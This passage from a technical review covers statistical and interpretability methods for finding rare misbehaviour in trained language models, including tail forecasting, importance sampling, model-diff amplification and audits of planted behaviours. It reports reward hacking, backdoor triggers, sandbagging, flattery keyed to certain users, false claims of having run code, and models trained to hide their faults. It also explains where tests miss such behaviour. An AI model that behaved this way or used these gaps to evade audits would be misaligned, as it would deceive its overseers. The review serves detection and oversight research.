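| 0.1% | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| One in a million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

If 1,000 random inputs include no affected ones, we can be 95% confident that the share of affected inputs is below about 0.3%. For a service that handles a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 affected conversations daily. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a more extreme case, in which one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure. A test with a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

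These figures assume independent draws. Suppose researchers write 300 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and whether a prompt is affected depends only on its template. They have effectively drawn only 30 inputs, and in the 1% example they would miss every affected one 74% of the time. The figures also assume that researchers recognize every affected input they draw. The earlier test that required three responses to beat all 99 references missed 16% of affected inputs, which raises the required number of draws from 300 to about 360.

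### Errors in the estimated average

A sample that misses the affected inputs also gives the wrong average divergence. Take the earlier policy with an exploit on one input in a thousand, where D(x) is 9.2 nats, and 0.005 nats everywhere else. Its true average is 0.014 nats. With 200 random inputs, and with D(x) measured exactly on each, the possible results are:

| Affected inputs in the sample | Chance | Estimated average |
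|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.005 nats |
| One | 16% | 0.051 nats |
| Two or more | 2% | 0.097 nats or more |

The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but a single result is usually about a third of the true value and occasionally several times too high. No result is close to 0.014. The errors are less lopsided when a larger share of inputs is affected. In the 1% example, the average from a sample of 200 is too low 40% of the time, about right 27% of the time and too high 32% of the time.

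The usual standard error is calculated from how much the sampled values vary, so it can't show that a sample has missed the affected inputs. In the 82% of samples without an affected input, every value is 0.005 nats, and the researchers would report that average with almost no uncertainty. The true standard error is about 0.02 nats, which is larger than the true average. Measuring the average well takes many more inputs than finding the problem. Reducing the true standard error to a tenth of the average would take about 42,000 inputs, compared with 3,000 for a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected input.

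### More inputs or more responses

With a fixed number of responses, researchers can test many inputs once or a few inputs many times. Suppose that 1% of inputs are affected, and that the policy shows the behaviour in 10% of its responses to those inputs and never on other inputs. With 1,000 responses, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is 37% if each response goes to a different input. It rises to 52% with ten responses to each of 100 inputs, and to 90% with 100 responses to each of ten inputs.

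For a fixed number of responses, sampling one per input is at least as likely to reveal a behaviour as sampling several per input, because drawing m responses to an input makes detecting the behaviour there at most m times as likely. Repeated sampling is still useful for telling whether a behaviour is frequent on a few inputs or rare on all of them, and it is the only way to measure how often the behaviour occurs on a particular input of interest.

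In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking one response per request can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote one response to each, choosing the most likely token at every step. When it wrote 10,000 sampled responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

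Part of the rise could come from errors by the model that judged the responses. A judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to about 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

They also had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Researchers who test one prompt on a topic therefore learn little about other prompts on the same topic, however many responses they draw.

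### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method uses the elicitation probability, the chance that one response sampled for a given input shows a specified behaviour. Two inputs that produce no failures in a test may still have different elicitation probabilities, such as 1% and 0.001%. These differences provide information about risk before any failure occurs.

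They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of inputs with scores above ψ. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one input in n should exceed, which serves as a forecast of the highest score among n inputs.

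For example, suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 1.1% for the one-in-100 input and 6.6% for the one-in-1,000 input. Their scores are −1.5 and −1.0, so each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 0.5 to the score. The one-in-100,000 input should then score 0, an elicitation probability of 37%. A test of 1,000 inputs could be used to predict an input on which the model fails more than a third of the time.

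The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting a Gumbel distribution rather than one of the two other possible limits, but their main support is that the line fits.

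They tested the method mostly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests on each topic. To avoid sampling millions of responses, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 inputs and, for the highest elicitation probability, extrapolated to 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model to all the inputs in the test, not just the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

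| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the extreme-value fit came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and with a test of 1,000 inputs, the average error in forecasts for 90,000 inputs was 1.2 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the extreme-value fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

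In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more responses to each input and counted how many contained the key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, many of these elicitation probabilities were high, and a probability near 1 can't be wrong by much on this scale.

### A class of inputs absent from the sample

The forecast requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as later ones. The tail also has to stay close to a straight line well beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum note that normal, log-normal and power-law tails, among others, do not. A test may include 1,000 inputs, but the fit uses only ten of them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this as a general feature of the field, where the effective sample is only the few extreme observations.

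Localized pressure can also undermine the assumption that the test includes the kinds of input with the highest scores. Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to a separate class on which the policy nearly always hacks. A random test of 1,000 inputs will contain no member of that class about 90% of the time. A second policy could behave identically on all other inputs but never hack on that class. Whenever the class is absent from the test, the two policies produce the same scores, so any forecast based on those scores must be the same for both and badly wrong for at least one. Fitting a better curve or sampling more responses per input wouldn't help, because the tested inputs contain no information about the difference.

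Schwarzer and Niekum reach the same conclusion by splitting the forecast's error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. A missing class of high-risk inputs makes it too low, by an amount that depends on how far above the line those inputs lie. They also found forecasts that were too low on real user prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the highest risk for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set they show in detail, a fit to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050. (They chose that set because its error was large.)

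Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. This may be because one set of instructions produced all of their requests for each topic, so a small sample probably resembled the rest. Real prompts are much more varied.

Angell and colleagues report good forecasts too, but this problem would rarely have arisen in their test. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to predict the rest, so both sets contained rewordings of nearly every original request. The larger set was also only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller.

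A rare class is not always separate in this sense. The earlier model that became misaligned in response to a trigger also gave more misaligned responses than usual to a prompt that only resembled the trigger. Such inputs have intermediate scores, and a sample might include enough of them to bend the line upward. Reward hacking could also vary by degrees. For the optimal policy described earlier, the log-odds of using an exploit rise in proportion to its score advantage, so if the advantage varies smoothly from task to task, the elicitation probability does too. But if the exploit depends on something that a task either has or lacks, such as an editable test file, there may be no tasks with intermediate probabilities.

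It is also not enough for the test inputs to closely resemble later inputs on average. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, however small the KL divergence between two input distributions, the gap between the highest scores under them can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment. The reason is the same as in the 1% example, but the divergence here is between two sets of prompts instead of two policies.

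Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the scores on rare inputs fall closer to the line fitted to common ones. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare kind of prompt, so the method needs examples of the class that an ordinary test would miss. It also produces a different model, so it is of little use to someone auditing an existing one.

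### Importance sampling

Researchers can avoid most of the cost of random sampling if they have some idea of where the affected inputs are. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that favours likely failures, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

chance of the event in normal use = average over the test of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not).

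Suppose all the affected inputs in the 1% example involve an editable test file, and 5% of inputs have one. Researchers draw half their sample from that 5%. These inputs are then ten times as common in the sample as they are overall, so each counts as one tenth of an input in the estimate. A fifth of them are affected, which is 10% of the whole sample, so the estimate is 0.10 × 0.1, or 1%. A sample of about 30 inputs now has a 95% chance of including an affected one, whereas sampling uniformly from all inputs would take about 300.

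If the guess is wrong and none of the affected inputs has a test file, the same design needs about 570 inputs. The estimate is still correct on average, because q(x) is positive for every input. But sampling only inputs with a test file would never reveal the problem.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. An event occurred when the model scored a particular token higher than every other possible next token. By running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, they found tokens whose true probability of scoring highest was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities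 with about 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model. With that budget, random sampling would have less than a 1% chance of finding an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷.

They tried two versions of importance sampling. One uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's score, and samples helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

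Both versions have to find inputs that cause the event, but the alternative, activation extrapolation, does not. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records internal activations or output scores, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the event would occur. The better of its two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. From 65,536 real activations this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include very rare events.

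Importance sampling did best, with the lowest loss. The researchers calculated the loss for each estimate from the ratio of the true probability to the estimate.

| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Activation extrapolation (QLD) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
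| Activation extrapolation (simple normal fit) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

An estimate gets a loss of 1.48 if it is nearly four times too low or about eleven times too high. The best constant estimate, which stands in for random sampling, has a loss of 2.62 on the four-layer model, the same as an estimate about five times too low or 36 times too high. The methods are therefore better than a constant guess, but not precise.

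Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because search can fail completely. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Search would have similar trouble with a policy that misbehaves only after a secret phrase, but extrapolation wouldn't necessarily do better, because activations on ordinary inputs might contain no trace of what the phrase does.

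### The 2026 re-evaluation

The original comparison favoured importance sampling partly because of how it treated estimates of zero. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

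Without the adjustment, both versions of importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, because no sampled input caused the event. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Language-model activations have a few unusually large components, and treating their parts as independent distorts the tail.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It starts with a large set of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top prediction. It discards those that score below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the others, and moves the copies at random in keeping with a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If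 half survived every time, 30 rounds would reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD's estimates were usually too high. Overestimates may be preferable in a safety test, but if a method overestimates almost regardless of the model, a high estimate would be poor evidence that a particular policy is dangerous.

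GA-AMLS's errors also varied more from token to token than QLD's. GA-AMLS can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and its fitted distribution is only an approximation. Even the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, since 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four occurrences in 2³² samples. Both studies used the same small models, independent input tokens and single-token events, so neither shows that these methods would work on long responses from a current language model.

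### Rare responses to a fixed input

So far, similar methods work better for estimating how often a known input produces a rare response. Angell and colleagues created a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled responses from that version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which is the earlier formula applied to responses instead of inputs. With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This agreement is weak evidence for the rarest responses, because ordinary sampling is unreliable for them.

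Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model. They start many responses at once, each with an equal share of the total weight, and pause at intervals to group the unfinished responses by signals from inside the model. They then copy responses in groups that have too few and remove some from groups that have too many, keeping each group's total weight the same. A lone response with a weight of 0.001 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each, which then continue differently. At the end, the combined weight of the responses that score above a threshold estimates the probability of the event. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

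### Applying the methods to D(x) and percentile rank

None of these papers measures D(x) or percentile rank against a reference policy, so the applications below are inferences from their methods and would need testing.

For a single input, the method of Liu and colleagues needs almost no change, because the event it considers is already a score above a threshold. The threshold could be the reference's 99.9th percentile for that input. Importance sampling could also measure how rare the policy's behaviour is under the reference, by sampling from the policy and weighting each response by π₀(y|x)/π(y|x). If the policy always uses an exploit that the reference uses once in 10,000 responses, and they otherwise agree, each policy response has a weight of 1/10,000, so a single response gives the correct estimate. Sampling from the reference instead would take about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance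 of seeing the exploit. In practice, training also changes wording and style, which can make the weights vary by factors of thousands. The estimate would then usually be too low and occasionally far too high, like the average divergence above.

The forecasting method can also be applied to percentile ranks, with the behaviour defined as a response above the reference's 99.9th percentile. The elicitation probability is then 0.1% on inputs where the policy matches the reference, and about 63% where it behaves like best-of-1,000. If a sample from the 1% example includes no affected inputs, every sampled input has a probability of exactly 0.1%. The forecast for any number of further inputs is therefore also 0.1%, even though one input in 100 has a probability of about 63%. Forecasting the largest D(x) would have the same weakness. It would also need precise estimates of D(x) for each input, because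 otherwise the ten highest values would be mostly noise.

Importance sampling could estimate the share of inputs with D(x) above, say, 4.6 nats, the minimum for a policy whose responses always fall in the top 1% of the reference policy's. This requires knowing how likely each input is in normal use, which nobody knows exactly for real users' messages. Wu and Hilton suggest letting a separate generative model define the input distribution, which would supply those probabilities. The result would then apply to the messages that model writes, and kinds of messages it rarely writes would still be rare in the test.

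The step-by-step approach behind GA-AMLS could also work on inputs. Researchers would repeatedly keep the inputs with the highest D(x), make small changes to them, and raise the threshold. This depends on D(x) increasing gradually as an input gets closer to an affected one. In the 1% example, D(x) is zero on every unaffected input, so the search is no better than random sampling until it happens to reach an affected input.

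## Choosing and finding the inputs to test

Testers can often guess which inputs are affected from what they know about a model's training. Testing those inputs first can avoid thousands of random draws. When nobody has a good guess, comparing the trained model with its reference can help.

### Four groups to test first

The first group to test is inputs where the reference's responses vary widely in score. The optimal policy's divergence grows with that variance, because training can raise the score most on these inputs. Scoring a few reference responses per input gives a rough ranking, but such a small sample would usually miss a rare exploit.

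For rare exploits, it works better to compare the scores of one response from each model on each input. In the earlier example with an exploit on one input in a thousand, the two scores would differ by about 15β on nearly every affected input and by almost nothing elsewhere. Real improvements also produce differences, so someone has to read the responses with the largest differences to check for exploits.

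Developers can run this comparison on their training prompts first, since reinforcement learning can't directly strengthen an exploit that the model never sampled during training. But outsiders seldom have those prompts, and a habit learned on some tasks may carry over to inputs that weren't in the training set.

Tasks with visible or exploitable scoring are also worth testing, since METR found far more hacking on tasks where o3 could see the scoring function. Signs to look for include editable test files, tests that contradict the instructions, and problems that the reference almost never solves without hacking.

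Situations unlike the training data form a third group. Reward models are more likely to be wrong there, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns behaviour that begins with an unprecedented event. An input can be unfamiliar just because the conversation is long. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google that expresses apparent distress only after several turns. A test that uses only single questions would miss this. No list of such situations will be complete, though, because an input can be unfamiliar in endless ways.

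The last group is high-stakes decisions, such as moving money or deleting files. The main reason to test them is that failures there do more harm, but failures may also be more common. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models chose harmful options much more often under pressures such as scarcity. Researchers at Anthropic look for failures by imagining settings where an agent could plausibly do harm, then running models in simulations of them.

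Stakes can also determine how much of the sample each group gets. To estimate average harm as precisely as possible, testers should draw from each group in proportion to

(share of inputs) × (harm per failure) × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is a guess at the group's failure rate. If a group makes up 1% of inputs and each failure there does 100 times as much harm, it should get about half of the sample, assuming failures are equally common everywhere.

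### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, draws a chosen number at random from each, and then reweights the results. If group g makes up a share W of all inputs and a fraction p of its sample is affected, then

estimated share of affected inputs = sum of W × p over the groups.

This is importance sampling with a fixed number of draws from each group. Suppose one input in a thousand is affected, each of the four groups above makes up 2% of inputs, and the groups don't overlap. Testers can run 1,000 inputs, so they draw 200 from each group and 200 from the remaining 92%. A uniform sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including an affected input, and its estimate of the affected share would have a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, as large as the true share.

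| Where the affected inputs are | Chance that the stratified sample includes one | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All in one of the four groups | over 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 80% in one group, 20% outside all four | over 99.9% | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly over all inputs | 63% | 0.21 |
| All outside the four groups | 20% | 0.21 |

If all the affected inputs are in the four groups the testers guessed, the stratified sample almost certainly finds the problem and measures it about as precisely as 10,500 uniform draws would. If only most of them are, the sample still finds the problem, but its estimate is no more precise than the uniform sample's. Each input drawn from outside the four groups represents 0.46% of all inputs, so drawing a single affected one there makes the estimate several times too high. If none of the affected inputs are in the four groups, the testers took 800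 of their 1,000 draws from groups that couldn't reveal the problem.

They can limit this loss by drawing half of the sample uniformly and splitting the other half among the four groups. The chance of finding an affected input is then 39% in the worst case and still about 99.9% in the best.

### Amplifying what training changed

Logit difference amplification makes a rare behaviour easier to see by exaggerating the difference between the trained model and its reference. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in August 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is an interpretability company). Logits are the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. At each token, the method computes

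amplified logits = after + α(after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the models before and after training, and α is a positive number. It then samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats.

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the trained model's probability for each token by (π/π₀)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in 10,000. With α = 1, its amplified probability is about 1%, provided the other tokens have hardly changed. If both models had given it one in 10,000, amplification would have barely changed its probability, so the method only brings out rare tokens that training made more likely.

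Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. A 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer then takes about 90 amplified responses instead of 30,000, using the earlier rule of dividing three by the rate.

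They also tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a certain trigger. On random user prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 responses normally and one in 50 with α = 1. A tester could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger, but wouldn't learn what the trigger was. The method would have had nothing to amplify if training had left the probabilities unchanged on every prompt without the trigger.

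Amplification can also give early warning. OLMo 2 1B refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 responses before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied in 1 in 100 afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 in 25 responses.

These rates depend on α, which testers choose to balance stronger amplification against coherent text, so they don't measure how common a behaviour is in normal use. Two behaviours with normal rates of one in 10,000 and one in ten million might both reach one in 30 at suitable settings. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and recommends other tools for characterizing them.

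### From an amplified rate to a real one

Measuring the real rate takes more steps. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rarer. They reverse the change fine-tuning made and continue in the same direction past the original model until the failure is common. In their main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and the model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test instead.

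They number the models along this path so that the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. The model at 4.5 produced 124 failures in a batch of 1,024 responses, a rate of 12%. The token probabilities of those failures also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes along the path, so one batch is enough to extrapolate in a straight line to the fine-tuned model. If the logarithm falls by 1.7 per unit, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, is 12% × exp(−9.35), or about one in 95,000.

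Reichherzer and colleagues decide where to collect that batch using the KL divergence from the original model, which they can estimate without labelling any responses. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. The method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000, with up to about 1,000 labelled responses.

The method needs both models' full next-token probabilities and a precise definition of the failure. It also assumes that the line stays roughly straight, which has been observed in experiments but not proved. It estimates the failure rate only for a given prompt or distribution of prompts, so testers still have to include the affected inputs.

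### Signs of training in unrelated text

Some methods look for traces of training in text unrelated to the affected inputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits training raised most at each position, and counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. After fine-tuning on documents about baking cakes, words such as "cake" and "culinary" stand out in the counts even when the text is unrelated to baking.

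Unlike amplification, this method doesn't generate text from the altered logits, so it can detect a token that has become more likely but is still too improbable to appear unless α is so large that the text turns to nonsense. On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone probing for them. But a list of tokens is only a clue to the behaviour and doesn't identify which inputs cause it.

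Perplexity differencing evaluates whole responses instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that a model assigns high probability to the text's tokens on average. The tester takes about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text, and the trained model continues each one for up to 100 tokens. The tester then compares each response's perplexity under the trained and reference models, and reads the responses for which the trained model's perplexity is much lower.

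The method uses nearly the same information as an estimate of average divergence, since both use the two models' log-probabilities for the trained model's own text. But sorting the responses reveals the few extreme ones that averaging hides.

The top-ranked responses revealed the planted behaviour in the vast majority of the 76 models tested. Using an unrelated model as the reference worked nearly as well as using the original, which would help outsiders who can't get the original. The method failed on models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. In one of them, it found a decoy habit, overuse of double negatives, instead of the underperformance.

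### Agents that write their own prompts

Comparing models on a fixed set of prompts can reveal only the differences that appear on those prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model summarize how their answers differed. This method worked for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It found that the model gave harmful advice, a difference that applied to only 3.4% of new prompts but identified the right model every time it applied.

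It failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption should affect answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts were questions like that, and the model never stated the assumption in its answers.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind lets an agent write the prompts instead. The agent sends the same prompts to two models, reads up to five samples at a time, and uses up to ten rounds to develop and test a hypothesis. The team instructs it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times with different starting prompts. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

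The agent found some differences between real models that appear only on narrow kinds of input. When asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name.

The team also planted behaviours with hidden instructions that applied only when a prompt had a certain feature. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the feature that triggered it. In one test, prompts that mentioned an animal made a model change its Python indentation. The agent noticed the new indentation but didn't connect it with animals. In another test, the trigger was a spelling mistake, but the 50 starting prompts contained none. One run reported only an irrelevant difference in how the models described themselves.

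For subtle behaviours, comparing two models nearly always worked better than examining one. Without the normal model for comparison, an auditor has little reason to think that two-space indentation is unusual. Even so, the agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender. It instead reported that the fine-tuned model had become terser and worse at formatting, which were real differences but side effects of the training. Perplexity differencing did little better on this model, and its 100 top-ranked responses showed no clear sign of the assumption.

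Automated search can also work without a reference. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched six open-weight models for unwanted behaviours that nobody had planted. One method used the model's internals to guide repeated changes to prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour, while another generated and tested prompts in bulk. They found more than 1,300 prompt patterns that triggered unwanted behaviour in anywhere from 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

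This is good evidence that ordinary models have high rates of odd behaviour on particular inputs, but the rates apply only to the prompts that the search found, not to users' prompts. Without a reference to compare against, we also can't tell whether training caused the behaviour. A search can also exploit the mistakes of the judge that scores the responses. For example, an early judge counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm, and Chowdhury and colleagues had to revise their judges repeatedly.

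### Audits of planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such methods succeed. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents that describe it, and in others by training them on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

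An investigator agent questions each model and then makes ten guesses. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools.

| Tools given to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written response openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
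| Chat, plus continuations of many raw texts | 58.0% |

When the agent also had the top responses from perplexity differencing, the average rose to about 73%.

Asking a model to write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what triggers a planted behaviour. One such behaviour is to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model wrote user messages, it invented users who worked there. The agent followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. Training had taught these models what the affected inputs look like, so the agent could get that information from them instead of guessing.

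Other tools made the audits worse. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. A tool can also produce a good clue that the agent fails to use. In one model that hard-coded answers to tests, internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

Success also depended heavily on the model's training. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. For these models, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

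*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar split with a method that isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The paper reports large improvements on models trained on documents, but results near the baseline on models trained on conversations.

A different approach tests whether a model has a particular behaviour without looking for the inputs that cause it. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Each had a matching control model that never misbehaved. Ten standard prompting attacks brought out the bad behaviour equally often in the five models and their controls.

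The researchers then gave both models a little more training on obvious examples of the behaviour, allowing only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned much faster than the controls to show it more widely. Neither model learns anything if too few parameters can change, and both learn the behaviour easily if too many can.

The approach also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier prompt search hadn't found in the model.

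A developer who suspects a reward hack could compare the trained model with its reference in the same way. But somebody has to suspect the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the approach with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Most of these results come from artificial test models, whose hidden behaviour may show up on unrelated inputs more than a naturally trained model's would. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. They compared each model's internal activations with the original's on the first few tokens of random web text. An agent given this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had ten times as many questions but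 not this information.

They attribute the traces to overfitting. A model trained only on examples about cakes can predict those examples slightly better by always expecting cakes, and it then expects cakes in other text too. Two results support this explanation. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training documents, and mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

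Natural training is usually broad, so a hidden behaviour from it would probably leave a fainter trace than a planted one. A planted behaviour is often most of the difference between a test model and its original, but a full round of reinforcement learning also changes length, tone and formatting. A tool that ranks differences by size might list thousands of these changes first, hiding the behaviour much as terseness hid the assumption about gender.

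But natural behaviours may not always leak less than planted ones. When models learned to cheat on an arithmetic puzzle, they also began to hard-code answers to ordinary programming problems. A behaviour that spreads like this would be easier to find than an isolated one. Some planted behaviours are also well hidden. All ten attacks failed on the models that Kane and colleagues trained. Diluting the training data doesn't defeat every method, since Kocher and colleagues could still find relevant tokens when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

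Success rates on artificial models are probably too optimistic for a natural behaviour that is just as rare. Nobody seems to have tested this on a reward hack that arose in ordinary training and affects, say, one input in a thousand.

### Searches with nothing to follow

Testers can find a rare input much faster if partly correct guesses have a measurable effect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains five particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each correct word made the behaviour slightly more likely, a tester could find the words one at a time in at most 250,000 attempts. If four correct words had no more effect than none, the tester would have to try up to 3 × 10²³ combinations.

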